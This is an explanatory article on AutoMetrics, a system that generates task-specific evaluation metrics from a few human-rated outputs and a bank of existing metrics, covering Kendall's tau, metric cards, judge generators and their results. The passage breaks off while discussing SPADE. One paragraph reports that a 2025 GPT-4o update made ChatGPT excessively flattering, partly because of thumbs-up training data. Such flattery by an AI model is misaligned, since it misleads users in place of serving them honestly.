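# Generating task-specific evaluation metrics from a few examples and a bank of existing metrics

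## The problem of scoring outputs on a new task

Metric generation automatically builds a measure of quality for a task that lacks one. A developer supplies a description of the task and a few dozen outputs that people have rated. A language model then proposes criteria, the software looks up existing metrics that might fit, and a statistical step keeps those that predict the ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Stanford University and American Express, describes the fullest published system of this kind.

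In this field, a metric is any procedure that scores an output, sometimes using the input or a reference answer as well. Some tasks have an obvious metric, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the correct answer, or running a program against its tests. Other tasks, such as travel planning, have no correct answer, and language models now let developers prototype systems for such tasks much faster than researchers can design the metrics.

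Travel requests in Ryan and colleagues' data illustrate the difficulty. One user wanted to visit Hong Kong and "spend less money", but the plan recommended Michelin-starred restaurants and private dining rooms, and it scored 1 out of 5. Another request read only "Kauai", and the reply, a five-day itinerary for a group of friends on a graduate student's budget, scored 2. A metric for travel plans has to score both correctly, though the fault is much less obvious in the Kauai plan than in the Hong Kong plan.

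### What the usual options cost

The most direct option is to ask people. Human ratings are the standard for judging every other option, because quality on a task like this is more or less what users think it is. They are also slow to collect, and a team has to pay for them again after every change, such as a rewritten prompt, because the new outputs have no ratings. For *DesignPref* (2025), a study of taste in visual design, 13 designers each spent about three hours writing short reasons for their choices on 106 pairs of designs. At $15.55 an hour, the 1,378 reasons cost roughly $600 in total. That is not much money, but it covers only one round of opinions on those 106 pairs.

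Standard text metrics sit at the other end of the price range. BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation in 2002, scores a text in a few milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in a model answer:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that the model answer also contains (with a cap on repeats), wₙ is the weight on sequences of that length, and BP is a penalty that lowers the score of outputs shorter than the model answer. Because BLEU needs a model answer, or reference, it is called a reference-based metric. It works tolerably for translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to share many words, but two good plans for a week in Sapporo may share almost none. In their documentation for BLEU, Ryan and colleagues advise against using it for open-ended work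 such as storytelling and dialogue.

A reference-free metric scores an output without comparing it to a reference answer, and some of these metrics take just as little computation. For example, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how hard a text is to read from its word and sentence lengths. But it doesn't measure whether an itinerary fits the traveller's budget, so one that sends a traveller on a hostel budget to a Michelin-starred restaurant can still score as easy to read.

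Developers train a reward model on human preferences so that it can give any response a single quality score. Ryan and colleagues say this typically takes thousands of labels, but their travel-planning data contain only 72 rated plans. A team can instead use an existing reward model, which can work well on tasks that resemble ordinary chat. However, the largest one in Ryan and colleagues' collection needs about 130 gigabytes of graphics memory and doesn't explain its scores.

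That leaves the LLM judge, a metric in which a language model follows a prompt to score an output. A hand-written judge is one whose prompt people wrote, and it takes almost no effort to set up. In Ryan and colleagues' comparisons, the hand-written judge uses the original human raters' instructions, which can contain very little detail. For product descriptions, the whole prompt is "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?" For travel plans, it is a request for an overall rating from extremely dissatisfied to extremely satisfied, with no criteria for a good plan.

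A longer prompt would spell that idea out. A criterion is one quality or requirement that a judge checks in an output, such as whether an itinerary fits the time available. A rubric is a set of written scoring instructions. In AutoMetrics it describes what scores of 1 to 5 look like on one criterion, while in work that reuses old rubrics it is the full set of criteria for one query.

Judges with rubrics have known faults. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, warn that seemingly minor changes in a prompt's wording can disrupt the grading, and Ryan and colleagues add that judges do not always follow the rubric. American Express' *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026), a plain-language companion to the AutoMetrics paper, describes such judges as fast and cheap but brittle. Better models may well reduce these faults, but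 they help much less with the harder problem that whoever writes the rubric must already know what users care about.

### Why the criteria need discovering

Most products collect much less detail than a rubric gives, only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a record of whether the user accepted a suggestion. For example, Ryan and colleagues use data from EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues built to help developers write automatic checks. The data contains 100 product descriptions that a language model wrote from product details and customer reviews, each graded good or bad. A description that invites the buyer to "indulge in the light, refreshing scent" of a Yardley soap got a thumbs-down, while one that offers the "refreshing sensation" of a Mermaid glycerin soap got a thumbs-up. Nobody could tell from those two labels alone why the grades differ.

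EvalGen treats a thumbs-up as a sign that the output passed every criterion, so a thumbs-down means that it failed at least one. With five criteria, there are 31 possible combinations of failures, and a thumbs-down doesn't identify which one occurred. The count also assumes that the five criteria are the right ones, which is uncertain on a new task.

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about binary votes in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, and give the example of a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI named an extra training signal, based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, as one of the contributing factors. Presumably some of those votes rewarded flattery, a quality hardly anyone would have put in a rubric.

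When users are asked what they want, their answers can be too abstract to predict which features of a text they will rate highly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who first stated how much seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Up to four models answered the same prompt, so responses could be compared for the same request and rater. Features that the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the seven attributes did. The stated priorities still carried some information, since people who cared about an attribute favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

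Written comments did better. People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. *AutoLibra*, another system that builds metrics, starts from such comments, for example one telling an AI agent not to click a disabled button again. These comments are useful when available, but AutoMetrics is for the more common case in which they aren't.

There is also some evidence that people cannot draw up a full list of criteria in advance. Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen and observed what they named criteria drift, in which the practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. Some went back and changed earlier grades. The sample is small, but the finding favours a system that derives criteria from graded outputs. It also means that the grades themselves are less settled than they look.

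### Kendall's tau by hand

Any system that proposes metrics needs a way to tell whether a metric tracks the human labels. Ryan and colleagues report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It ignores the size of the scores and looks only at whether the metric and the people put outputs in the same order. Suppose four travel plans have these scores:

| Plan | Human rating (1–5) | Metric score | The same opinion as a thumb |
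|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | up |
| B | 4 | 0.6 | up |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | down |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | down |

Four plans make six pairs. The metric and the human ratings agree on the order of every pair except B and C, where people preferred B but the metric gives C the higher score. With no ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

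*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives that, without ties, tau equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one. A tau of 0 means 50 pairs in 100 are in the right order, the same as random guessing, and a tau of 0.3 means 65 are. The best ready-made metric that Ryan and colleagues could pick for travel plans reached 0.07, which would be about 54 pairs in 100 by the same conversion.

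Coarse ratings spoil the arithmetic. If the users had given only thumbs, A and B would tie, and so would C and D. Four pairs remain, of which the metric gets three right and one wrong. Dividing the difference by all six pairs gives 0.33. Dividing by the four untied pairs gives 0.5. The common variant tau-b uses a compromise,

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)),

where C and D count agreeing and disagreeing pairs, T_h counts pairs that tie only in the human labels and T_m pairs that tie only in the metric. Here that is 2 / √(6 × 4), or 0.41. So one metric, on four plans about which nobody has changed their mind, scores anything from 0.33 to 0.67. Even a metric that put both liked plans above both disliked ones would reach only 0.82 on tau-b if it never tied.

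Such ties are common. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that expert scores tied on 53% of pairs in one large set of English-German translations. An LLM judge running on GPT-4 tied on 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages, while two trained metrics that return decimal scores tied on about 1% or less. The paper recommends measuring the share of pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly marks as tied. For AutoMetrics, this means that a tau on thumbs-up/thumbs-down data and a tau on 1–100 ratings are not quite comparable, so it is safer to compare methods on one task than to compare results between tasks.

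### The pipeline in outline

AutoMetrics takes a task description and a set of outputs with human labels, usually fewer than 100, and works in four steps: generate, retrieve, regress, report. First, a language model compares high-rated with low-rated outputs and writes new criteria, from which the system builds 17 LLM judges by default. The same model, called the backbone model, acts as the judge throughout a run. Next, the system pools these generated metrics with MetricBank, a library of 48 existing metrics, and retrieves the 30 that look most relevant to the task. It then scores the labelled outputs with all 30 and fits a regression that predicts the human labels from the scores. It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, or fewer if higher scores on a generated metric turn out to predict lower human labels. According to the toolkit's documentation, the user ends up with one combined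 metric to run on further outputs and, from the last step, a report with the weights, the correlation with human labels, the running time and feedback on individual examples.

On the product descriptions, Ryan and colleagues show this result:

| Metric | What it checks | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content avoidance | No links, generic phrases or references to product weaknesses | 26.3% |
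| Prompt-optimised judge | Overall quality, under instructions that an optimiser rewrote | 23.6% |
| Tone and voice (rubric) | Active voice, positive language, no mention of weaknesses | 19.9% |
| Search engine optimisation | Natural use of the product name and key features as keywords | 15.3% |
| Examples-based judge | Overall quality, with graded descriptions in the prompt as a guide | 14.9% |

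A developer can learn far more from this list than from the 100 thumbs ratings alone, and can dispute it or act on it. But the five metrics are not necessarily the graders' actual reasons. Another run on the same data, which Ryan and colleagues print in their appendix, produced a list that only partly overlaps with the first: formatting, strength of the call to action, use of customer reviews, avoidance of weaknesses, and an examples-based judge. These metrics also predict what the graders liked, whereas a shopper might prefer a description that mentions the soap's weaknesses.

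### Banks of metrics and banks of rubrics

MetricBank holds finished metrics, which AutoMetrics runs unchanged. For a new task, AutoMetrics chooses only which of them to keep and how much weight to give each. A toxicity classifier, for example, scores a travel plan the same way it scores a chat message.

Other systems, such as RubricRAG, keep a bank of past rubrics, each tied to one earlier query. They find rubrics for similar queries and have a language model rewrite them for the new one. Some rewriting is usually unavoidable. For example, one of the rubrics AutoMetrics generated for travel plans covers local culture, and its examples of good content include snow monkeys, miso ramen and KFC for Christmas, a Japanese custom. One user in the same data was going to Yangzhou, China. The rubric's underlying idea, that a plan should name particular local dishes and seasonal customs, still applies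 to that trip, but the Japanese examples need to be replaced.

Weighting avoids that work but needs human labels. With few labels, a stored metric can match the ratings by luck, so the AutoMetrics toolkit skips MetricBank by default when the user has 100 or fewer rated outputs and relies on the metrics it has just generated.

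## How a bank of metrics is assembled

MetricBank began as a list of metrics that researchers already used. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveys 110 papers from 2023: all 36 from the main track of INLG, a specialist conference on language generation, and 74 from the generation track of ACL, a much larger conference on language processing. These papers used automatic metrics 634 times, under 283 different names. Many names were variants of one idea, so the survey groups them into families. (Its text gives 38 families, but its usage table lists 34, the number that Ryan and colleagues repeat.) The BLEU family had the most uses, with 95, followed by ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, with 92, while readability formulas had four.

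Ryan and colleagues ranked the families by use and implemented 28 metrics from the top 16. They added 12 more from software libraries and from MetaMetrics, an earlier system that combines existing metrics by regression. They chose the last eight individually, which brought the total to 48. Four of the eight are reward models. Three of these ranked high on a public leaderboard at the time, and the fourth scores the steps of a mathematical solution. Three more are small classifiers that add variety and take little compute. The eighth, SALSA, scores simplified sentences. Ryan and colleagues included it as one of the best metrics for SimpEval, a set of rated sentence simplifications on which they also tested AutoMetrics. If anything, including SALSA makes that test harder for AutoMetrics, because one of the baselines is the best single metric in the bank.

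The survey's ranking does not fully explain the list. At least 14 of the 48 metrics belong to families outside the top 16, but only 12 came from libraries and MetaMetrics. So although the bank's contents are known, it is unclear exactly how each metric was chosen.

### What the metrics compute

Of the 48 metrics, 29 need a reference answer, and 19 of those compare strings of characters or words. Eight of the 19 measure edits. Levenshtein distance, for example, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Turning "Kauai" into "Hawaii" takes three edits, which change K to H, change u to w and add an i at the end. An itinerary that named the wrong island throughout would therefore score almost as well as one that named the right island.

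The other 11 metrics count overlap, mostly of word sequences. BLEU measures how many of the output's words appear in the reference. ROUGE puts more emphasis on how much of the reference appears in the output, which suits summaries because a common fault in them is leaving something out.

Embedding metrics try to give credit for the same meaning in different words. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Each word in the reference is then paired with its closest match in the output:

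R = Σᵢ idf(xᵢ) · maxⱼ(xᵢ · x̂ⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of a reference word, x̂ⱼ is the vector of an output word, and idf gives rare words more weight. If the reference has "cheap" where the output has "inexpensive", BLEU counts no match, but BERTScore gives most of the credit it would give an exact match.

Trained scorers learn from examples what a good output looks like. LENS, for example, was trained on people's ratings of simplified sentences and predicts the rating a new one would get. Classifiers measure narrower properties, such as whether a text is toxic or how positive it sounds. One small classifier estimates a text's educational value, and developers have used it to look for textbook-quality training data.

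The reward models are the most general metrics in the bank. The largest, INF-ORM, is a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and its training accounted for how strongly people preferred one response to another.

A few metrics fit none of these groups. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a language model predicts the text and serves as a rough check on fluency.

### A common interface

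All these metrics have to work in the same pipeline, so Ryan and colleagues gave them the same basic interface. Each metric takes the generated text, plus the input or reference if needed, and returns a number. It can also return written feedback. A string distance returns only a number, but an LLM judge can also give the reasons for its score, and a developer can check whether they make sense.

Other libraries build more of the differences between metrics into the code. According to gec-metrics' *Metric Development*, a developer adding a metric to this grammar correction library picks one of several templates, depending on whether the metric needs a reference. According to mbrs' *How to define a new metric*, developers mark each metric for which a lower score is better, such as translation edit rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to correct a translation. MetricBank records whether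 a higher or lower score is better in the metric's documentation. A mistake there would have little effect on the final score, because the regression can give a stored metric a negative weight.

The shared interface hides some differences between metrics. MAUVE, for example, is meant to compare a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones, so its score for a single travel plan is hard to interpret. That score still enters the regression in the same way as the others.

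The toolkit saves each metric's results to disk to avoid repeating slow computations, as Ryan and colleagues explain in its documentation. It computes a new score only if the texts or the metric's settings have changed.

### What a metric card records

Every metric in the bank comes with a metric card, a standard document for people choosing a metric and for the software that searches the bank. Ryan and colleagues modelled it on the cards that developers already write for machine-learning models and datasets. It has seven parts, shown here with the contents of the BLEU card:

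| Part | What the BLEU card contains |
|---|---|
| Metric details | Surface-level similarity; range 0 to 1; higher is better; needs a reference but not the input; the formula |
| Intended use | Translation, summarisation and turning data into text; not storytelling or dialogue |
| Implementation | Three software libraries, with SacreBLEU as the standard; computing time grows with output length times reference length |
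| Known limitations | Penalises valid paraphrases and acceptable short outputs; cannot tell whether a differently worded translation keeps the meaning |
| Related metrics | ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore |
| Further reading | The original 2002 paper, a paper on SacreBLEU, a tutorial and software documentation |
| Card authors | Michael J. Ryan, with drafting help from ChatGPT |

The warning about short outputs follows from the formula. BLEU's length penalty is

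BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)),

where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. An eight-word output with a ten-word reference gets e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. It therefore loses 22% of its score even if every word is right. That is reasonable for a translation that dropped two words, but much less so for a summary that did without them.

Implementation details matter because they can affect whether scores are comparable. BLEU has several settings, and different programs can give scores that are not comparable. Yet Schmidtová and colleagues found that 63.6% of the papers that used BLEU gave no implementation details.

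Papers usually don't explain why they use a metric, either. In the same survey, 76.9% of metric uses came with no reason, and another 10.3% followed earlier work. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers on natural-language generation (NLG) and found that only 21% to 36% stated which quality the metric was supposed to measure. A card at least records that quality, though "surface-level similarity" is very different from anything a traveller would ask for.

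### Drafting cards with a language model

Writing 48 cards by hand is slow, so Ryan and colleagues published a prompt for producing first drafts with a language model. The model receives the paper that introduced the metric, documentation from existing software, the blank template and the BLEU card as an example. The prompt also includes suggested standard terms for fields such as task and metric type, so that the same task isn't listed as "summarization" on one card and "text compression" on another.

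The prompt repeatedly forbids guessing. If the materials don't cover a point, the model should leave it blank or write "Needs more information". It must copy the citation exactly, including the full list of authors, and should avoid web links unless it is confident of them. Ryan and colleagues explain in the prompt that invented details would leave later researchers and engineers "confused and led astray". A more immediate risk is that AutoMetrics, which uses the cards to find metrics for a task, could select a metric to evaluate a chatbot because its card falsely says it suits dialogue.

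But the prompt also asks the model to fill out every required section thoroughly, and the two instructions conflict. The conflict is probably worst for known limitations, since people who introduce a metric have little reason to dwell on its faults. Ryan and colleagues seem to have expected this, because they give limitations and biases as their example of what a paper might omit. The remaining safeguard is human review, and the template includes a standard statement that the author has reviewed the whole card. The BLEU card includes this statement.

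That check is harder to keep up during a run, when AutoMetrics also writes a card for each metric it generates. The default settings produce 17 new cards, and presumably nobody reads them before the software uses them.

### What the metrics cost to run

Ryan and colleagues also measured what each stored metric needs in graphics memory, main memory and time. Their figures are the upper ends of confidence intervals, so they are nearer to a bad case than to a typical one. One example of each kind gives an idea of the range:

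| Kind | Example | Graphics memory | Main memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Levenshtein distance | none | 729 MB | under 1 ms |
| Word overlap | ROUGE | none | 726 MB | 487 ms |
| Embedding similarity | BERTScore | 8 MB | 1.5 GB | 1,303 ms |
| Trained scorer | LENS | none | 3.3 GB | 3,408 ms |
| Classifier | Toxicity | 485 MB | 1.4 GB | 39 ms |
| Reward model | INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 129.6 GB | 2.0 GB | 1,041 ms |

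Memory use depends mostly on model size. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up about 140 billion bytes, roughly the 129.6 GB in the table if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes. A second reward model has only 27 billion parameters but needs 104 GB, probably because it was loaded at four bytes per parameter. Both need far more memory than a desktop graphics card has. The smallest general reward model, with 3 billion parameters, needs 6 GB and takes 61 milliseconds, so a team without a large server can still run a reward model.

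Running time is less predictable: the slowest metric in the bank, TER, uses no neural network but takes up to 26 seconds. ParaScoreFree, a metric for paraphrases, takes up to 12 seconds. If these times are for one output, as seems likely, TER could take more than two and a half hours to score SimpEval's 360 sentences. Some of the other metrics may have been slow because of the set-up. BERTScore and LENS both use neural networks but used almost no graphics memory, which suggests that they ran on the ordinary processor and would be faster on a graphics card.

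Running all 48 metrics on every new task would therefore require a large server and take a long time, so AutoMetrics runs only a selection.

### Other collections

Most of the metrics in MetricBank are available elsewhere. The earlier collections TorchMetrics and lighteval store metrics as code for people who already work with PyTorch or Hugging Face, two widely used sets of machine-learning tools. They make a metric easy to run once a developer has chosen it. Ryan and colleagues say that MetricBank includes all the text-generation metrics in TorchMetrics and lighteval, so its main additions are the cards and a way to search them.

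Evidently and DeepEval come from companies that sell tools for monitoring AI products. Most metrics in such collections work only on the company's own platform, but Evidently and DeepEval both have open-source versions. DeepEval also recommends metrics through a fixed tree of questions, such as whether the application looks up documents before it answers and whether safety is a priority. Fixed questions are predictable and cost nothing to run, but they can only lead to metrics that someone has already placed in the tree. A search over cards can also find metrics that AutoMetrics has just generated.

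Zammarchi's thesis at the University of Bologna describes NLG-Metricverse, an earlier library that also documents its metrics in a standard way and sorts them into formal categories. It can calculate how closely metrics agree with one another and with human ratings. A user could compare metrics with it much as AutoMetrics does, but the user has to choose which ones to use.

MetaMetrics is the most similar method and uses its own regression. It covers tasks such as summarisation and image captioning, but it does not write new metrics, so it needs existing metrics that suit the task.

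### What popularity leaves out

Choosing metrics by popularity is quick and hard to criticise as favouritism, but it makes the bank reflect common practice in the surveyed papers. Summarisation was the most common task in the survey, with 23 papers, and is a listed use for about half the metrics in MetricBank. Code generation is a listed use for only two. Because the papers gave no reason for most of their metric uses, a high count is weak evidence that a metric works well.

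Newer metrics are also less likely to be included. Schmidtová and colleagues counted eight new metrics that their creators had named and proposed for future use, but MetricBank contains only one of them, LENS.

A more surprising gap is that MetricBank has at least five older translation metrics but not COMET, a trained one. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract data from 3,334 papers published from 2020 to 2025, and found that COMET had been the second most common translation metric, after BLEU, every year since 2022. COMET is probably missing because the survey used to build MetricBank covered only the generation track at ACL, and most translation papers were probably in another track. Only 10 of the surveyed papers dealt with translation.

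Yang and colleagues found that under 1% of papers used LLM judges before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. MetricBank stores no prompted judges, because AutoMetrics generates new ones for each task. Leaving them out may be an advantage, since only 254 of the 679 papers that used such judges compared them with human ratings. BLEU and ROUGE have remained among the most common metrics, so a new survey using the same rule would probably rank them near the top again.

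The bank does not seem to have grown since the paper. In the toolkit's documentation, Ryan and colleagues advertise "40+ built-in metrics", and the 22 they list as needing extra software are all among the original 48. Users can write and add their own metrics.

For most new tasks, though, the need for reference answers matters more than any missing metric. Of the five datasets in Ryan and colleagues' main experiments, only SimpEval has reference answers. On the other four, AutoMetrics can use just the 19 reference-free metrics, and seven of those suit only certain tasks. Six compare the output with a source text, such as a summary with the article it summarises, and one checks mathematical reasoning. That leaves 12 for a travel plan. Nine of these measure properties such as reading level, sentiment, toxicity or variety of wording, and only the other three, which are general reward models,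 are meant to assess whether the plan is a good response.

If AutoMetrics keeps any metrics from the bank, they are nearly always reward models. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a few reward models and other model-based metrics could replace most of the bank.

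## Writing new criteria from rated examples

Because the bank holds so few metrics that suit a travel plan, AutoMetrics relies mostly on metrics it writes itself. Ryan and colleagues give the backbone model the task description, a list of highly rated outputs and a list of poorly rated ones. They can also add the name of the rating, such as "helpfulness". The model then lists, in order of importance, "axes of variation", which are differences that could explain why people preferred the first list to the second. It gives each axis a name and a one-sentence explanation, and each axis becomes a criterion.

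For the product descriptions, one axis was formatting. According to its explanation, "Good examples strictly follow Markdown structure", whereas bad ones contain links or markup errors. The LLM judge applying this criterion receives the explanation, the task description and the text to score, but not the examples. The explanation therefore has to include, in a sentence or two, whatever the model that wrote it learned from the examples.

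An axis is only a guess, because the raters gave each output one overall grade and no reasons. If the best-liked travel plans all happened to be for winter trips, a mention of snow would separate the two lists as well as good advice does. AutoMetrics therefore writes more criteria than it needs and later uses regression to drop those that don't predict the ratings.

### From rated plans to a rubric

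The low-rated outputs include the extravagant Hong Kong plan and a reply, scored 2, that only asked the user going to Yangzhou how many days the trip would last. In one run, the model compared low-rated plans with better ones and named an axis "Cultural and Local Integration". A very similar axis from the same run has the explanation "Incorporates authentic local traditions, cuisine, and unique regional activities."

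For a judge with a single criterion, the writing stops there. For a rubric, the backbone model takes a second step. It gets good and bad examples again, along with the name and description of the axis, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The main requirements in the resulting rubric are:

| Score | Local experiences | Food | Links to local resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or irrelevant suggestions such as luxury dining on a budget trip | No authentic recommendations | Not mentioned |
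| 2 | One or two generic ones, such as visiting a market | Vague advice to try the local cuisine | Missing |
| 3 | One or two specific ones, such as a named monkey park | One or two authentic options, such as miso ramen | Few |
| 4 | Three or four | Two or three specific options | One or two |
| 5 | Five or more | Three or more, described in detail | Three or more |

Parts of this probably came from specific rated plans. The luxury dining on a budget trip matches the Hong Kong plan, and the examples at the top of the scale, such as the winter illuminations in Sapporo, presumably come from a well-rated plan for northern Japan.

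The rubric's numbers are harder to justify, because the raters never said that five local experiences are better than four, or that a plan needs three links. The model invented those thresholds, and they account for much of the rubric's apparent gain in precision over the one-sentence criterion. A plan with six excellent local experiences and no links doesn't fit any of the five levels, so the judge has to decide which requirement matters more.

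### The eight generators

Ryan and colleagues tested eight ways of generating a metric. Five need few resources. The simplest is the **single-criterion** judge, which scores an output from 1 to 5 on one axis. The **rubric** judge also gets a description of each score. A variant of the rubric judge gives the generated rubric to **Prometheus**, a specialised judging model, instead of the backbone model.

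For **code generation**, the model writes a short Python function for each axis. The system runs the function on a sample, and if it fails, a language model tries once to repair it. Code is fast, gives repeatable scores, and is clearly the better choice for some criteria. For example, AutoMetrics created an LLM judge to estimate the readability of the simplified sentences "using standardized metrics" such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which ordinary software can calculate exactly. But it is hard to write a short function that checks whether an itinerary is realistic.

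The last cheap method, **G-Eval**, turns the axis into a numbered list of evaluation steps. The judge writes a brief rationale and then a score from 1 to 5. Instead of using that score directly, the software looks up how likely the model was to write each of the five digits at that point and takes the weighted average:

ŝ = Σₛ s · P(s | prompt, rationale), for s = 1 to 5

Suppose the judge gives one plan a 10% chance of a 3, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5. The weighted score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. If a second plan has the chances of 3 and 5 reversed, it gets 3.8. An ordinary judge would most likely give both plans a 4, so G-Eval can separate outputs that would otherwise tie. But it needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

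The other three methods learn more directly from the ratings and take more time or computation. One **fine-tunes** ModernBERT-large, a small language model, to predict the human rating, so scoring doesn't need an LLM judge.

Another method puts examples of rated outputs in the judge's prompt. The system divides the rated outputs into five groups from worst to best and samples equally from each, using as many examples as the prompt can reasonably hold. It tries five sets of examples and keeps the one that brings the judge's scores closest to the human ratings.

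The last method uses **MIPROv2**, a program that rewrites prompts and adds examples to them. The hand-written prompt for code completion is just a question about whether the judge would accept the edit. MIPROv2's version gives the judge the role of a code reviewer for "mission-critical systems" such as medical devices, and a list of checks on logic, syntax and unusual inputs. The data contain ordinary coding suggestions, so the medical devices are presumably there only because something in that prompt, perhaps its stern tone, improved the match with people's decisions.

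### How well they predict ratings

Ryan and colleagues compared the generators on 31 combinations of a dataset and a rating, such as chatbot replies rated for verbosity. They generated metrics from training data in five separate runs and measured Kendall's tau on validation data. They covered all 31 combinations with Qwen3-32B as the backbone model, but only 12 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The middle column below averages the published Qwen3-32B results over the same 12 so the two models can be compared.

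| Generator | Qwen3-32B, all 31 | Qwen3-32B, shared 12 | GPT-4o-mini, shared 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 0.159 | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| G-Eval | 0.206 | 0.338 | 0.411 |
| Single criterion | 0.281 | 0.413 | 0.426 |
| Rubric | 0.263 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| Rubric with Prometheus | 0.276 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.108 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.323 | 0.420 | 0.379 |
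| MIPROv2 | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.456 |

Most of GPT-4o-mini's large apparent advantage over Qwen3-32B as a judge comes from the choice of tasks, as the middle column shows. For example, just leaving out the other 19 combinations raises Qwen3-32B's result for single criteria from 0.281 to 0.413.

Missing results also make Prometheus look better than it should in comparison, because its average of 0.276 covers only 21 of the 31 combinations. On those 21, single criteria average about 0.315 and ordinary rubrics about 0.287, so Prometheus, a specialised judge, did worse than both. The fine-tuned model is missing results for two combinations in each set.

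There also seems to be a copying error. The two tasks from EvalGen, one on product descriptions and one on medical transcripts, have identical results for all eight generators with both backbone models, down to the confidence intervals. Two different tasks are very unlikely to produce the same 16 results by chance. Dropping one of the duplicate rows changes the averages over all 31 tasks by less than 0.01 for Qwen3-32B and by at most about 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini, so the error matters mainly to readers interested in the medical task.

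The averages don't show some large differences between tasks. Code generation was the best cheap method for rating verbosity in HelpSteer, an older set of rated chatbot replies, with a tau of 0.290 against 0.193 for single criteria. That makes sense, because a program can count words. Code reached only 0.252 when judging whether a simplified sentence kept its meaning, while single criteria reached 0.590.

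Fine-tuning did badly almost everywhere, and where it looked better the results were too variable to trust. Its tau for travel plans was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.472. A few dozen plans are probably too few to train even a small model.

Neither rubrics nor single criteria were clearly better, even though rubrics are more detailed and take an extra step to write. With Qwen3-32B, single criteria beat rubrics on 25 of the 31 combinations, but rubrics were slightly ahead on travel plans, at 0.448 to 0.429. With GPT-4o-mini, rubrics had a slightly higher average.

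Putting examples in the judge's prompt gave the best average with Qwen3-32B and the best result on travel plans, 0.558. But this judge returns only an overall score, so it may predict that users will dislike a plan without giving the developer a criterion to work on. The comparison may also understate the performance of methods that need less compute. These produced ten metrics per run, and the published figures seem to be averages for individual metrics, but combining ten different criteria could work better than using any one of them.

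By default, AutoMetrics generates 10 single-criterion judges, 5 rubric judges, 1 examples-based judge and 1 judge with a prompt from MIPROv2. The regression can then select from many criteria that take little compute to generate, plus two stronger overall judges. The default set omits code generation, even though it did well on countable qualities such as length.

### Revising criteria that misjudge

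AutoMetrics writes its criteria once and then selects among them, while an earlier system, AutoCalibrate, also revises them. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 a few texts with expert scores and had it infer the scoring rules. They repeated this with different random samples and kept the drafts that best reproduced the experts' scores. For each of these drafts, they collected the texts on which GPT-4 and the experts strongly disagreed and asked GPT-4 to revise the draft in light of them. Finally, they tested the drafts and revisions together and kept the best one.

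After seeing its mistakes, GPT-4 revised one set of criteria for the fluency of news summaries, adding that a summary should use the correct format and not, for example, be a list of bullet points. The tau for that set rose from 0.56 to 0.58.

Across four qualities of news summaries, GPT-4 averaged 0.516 without criteria and 0.573 with AutoCalibrate's. For relevance, drafting raised tau from 0.511 to 0.550 and revision raised it to 0.585, so revision contributed nearly half the gain. Revision helped much less for coherence, raising tau from 0.531 to 0.540. AutoMetrics might benefit from a similar revision step, at least for criteria that almost work.

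Liu and colleagues also compared general descriptions of good and bad texts with criteria that describe each score separately, and found no significant difference. Similarly, single criteria and rubrics performed about equally well in AutoMetrics. For all of Liu and colleagues' tasks, 8 to 12 examples in the prompt were enough to draft effective criteria.

However, AutoCalibrate's task was easier. The experts had already scored each summary separately for qualities such as fluency and relevance, so GPT-4 only had to infer what they meant by those words. When a travel plan has just one overall rating, AutoMetrics also has to identify which qualities affected the rating.

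### Criteria from developers

Criteria can also come from a developer's prompt, which exists before anyone has rated an output. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied how developers edited the prompts of 19 applications. In its running example, a developer asks a language model to explain why a user should watch a film, sees an answer that mentions the user's ethnicity, and adds an instruction against it. The SPADE system turns each such edit into assertions, which are pass-or-fail checks written in Python, some of which ask a language model a yes-or-no question.

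A few edits can yield more than 50 assertions, many of them redundant or wrong. SPADE uses a small set of labelled outputs to choose among them, with two measures:

coverage = bad outputs flagged / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs flagged / all good outputs

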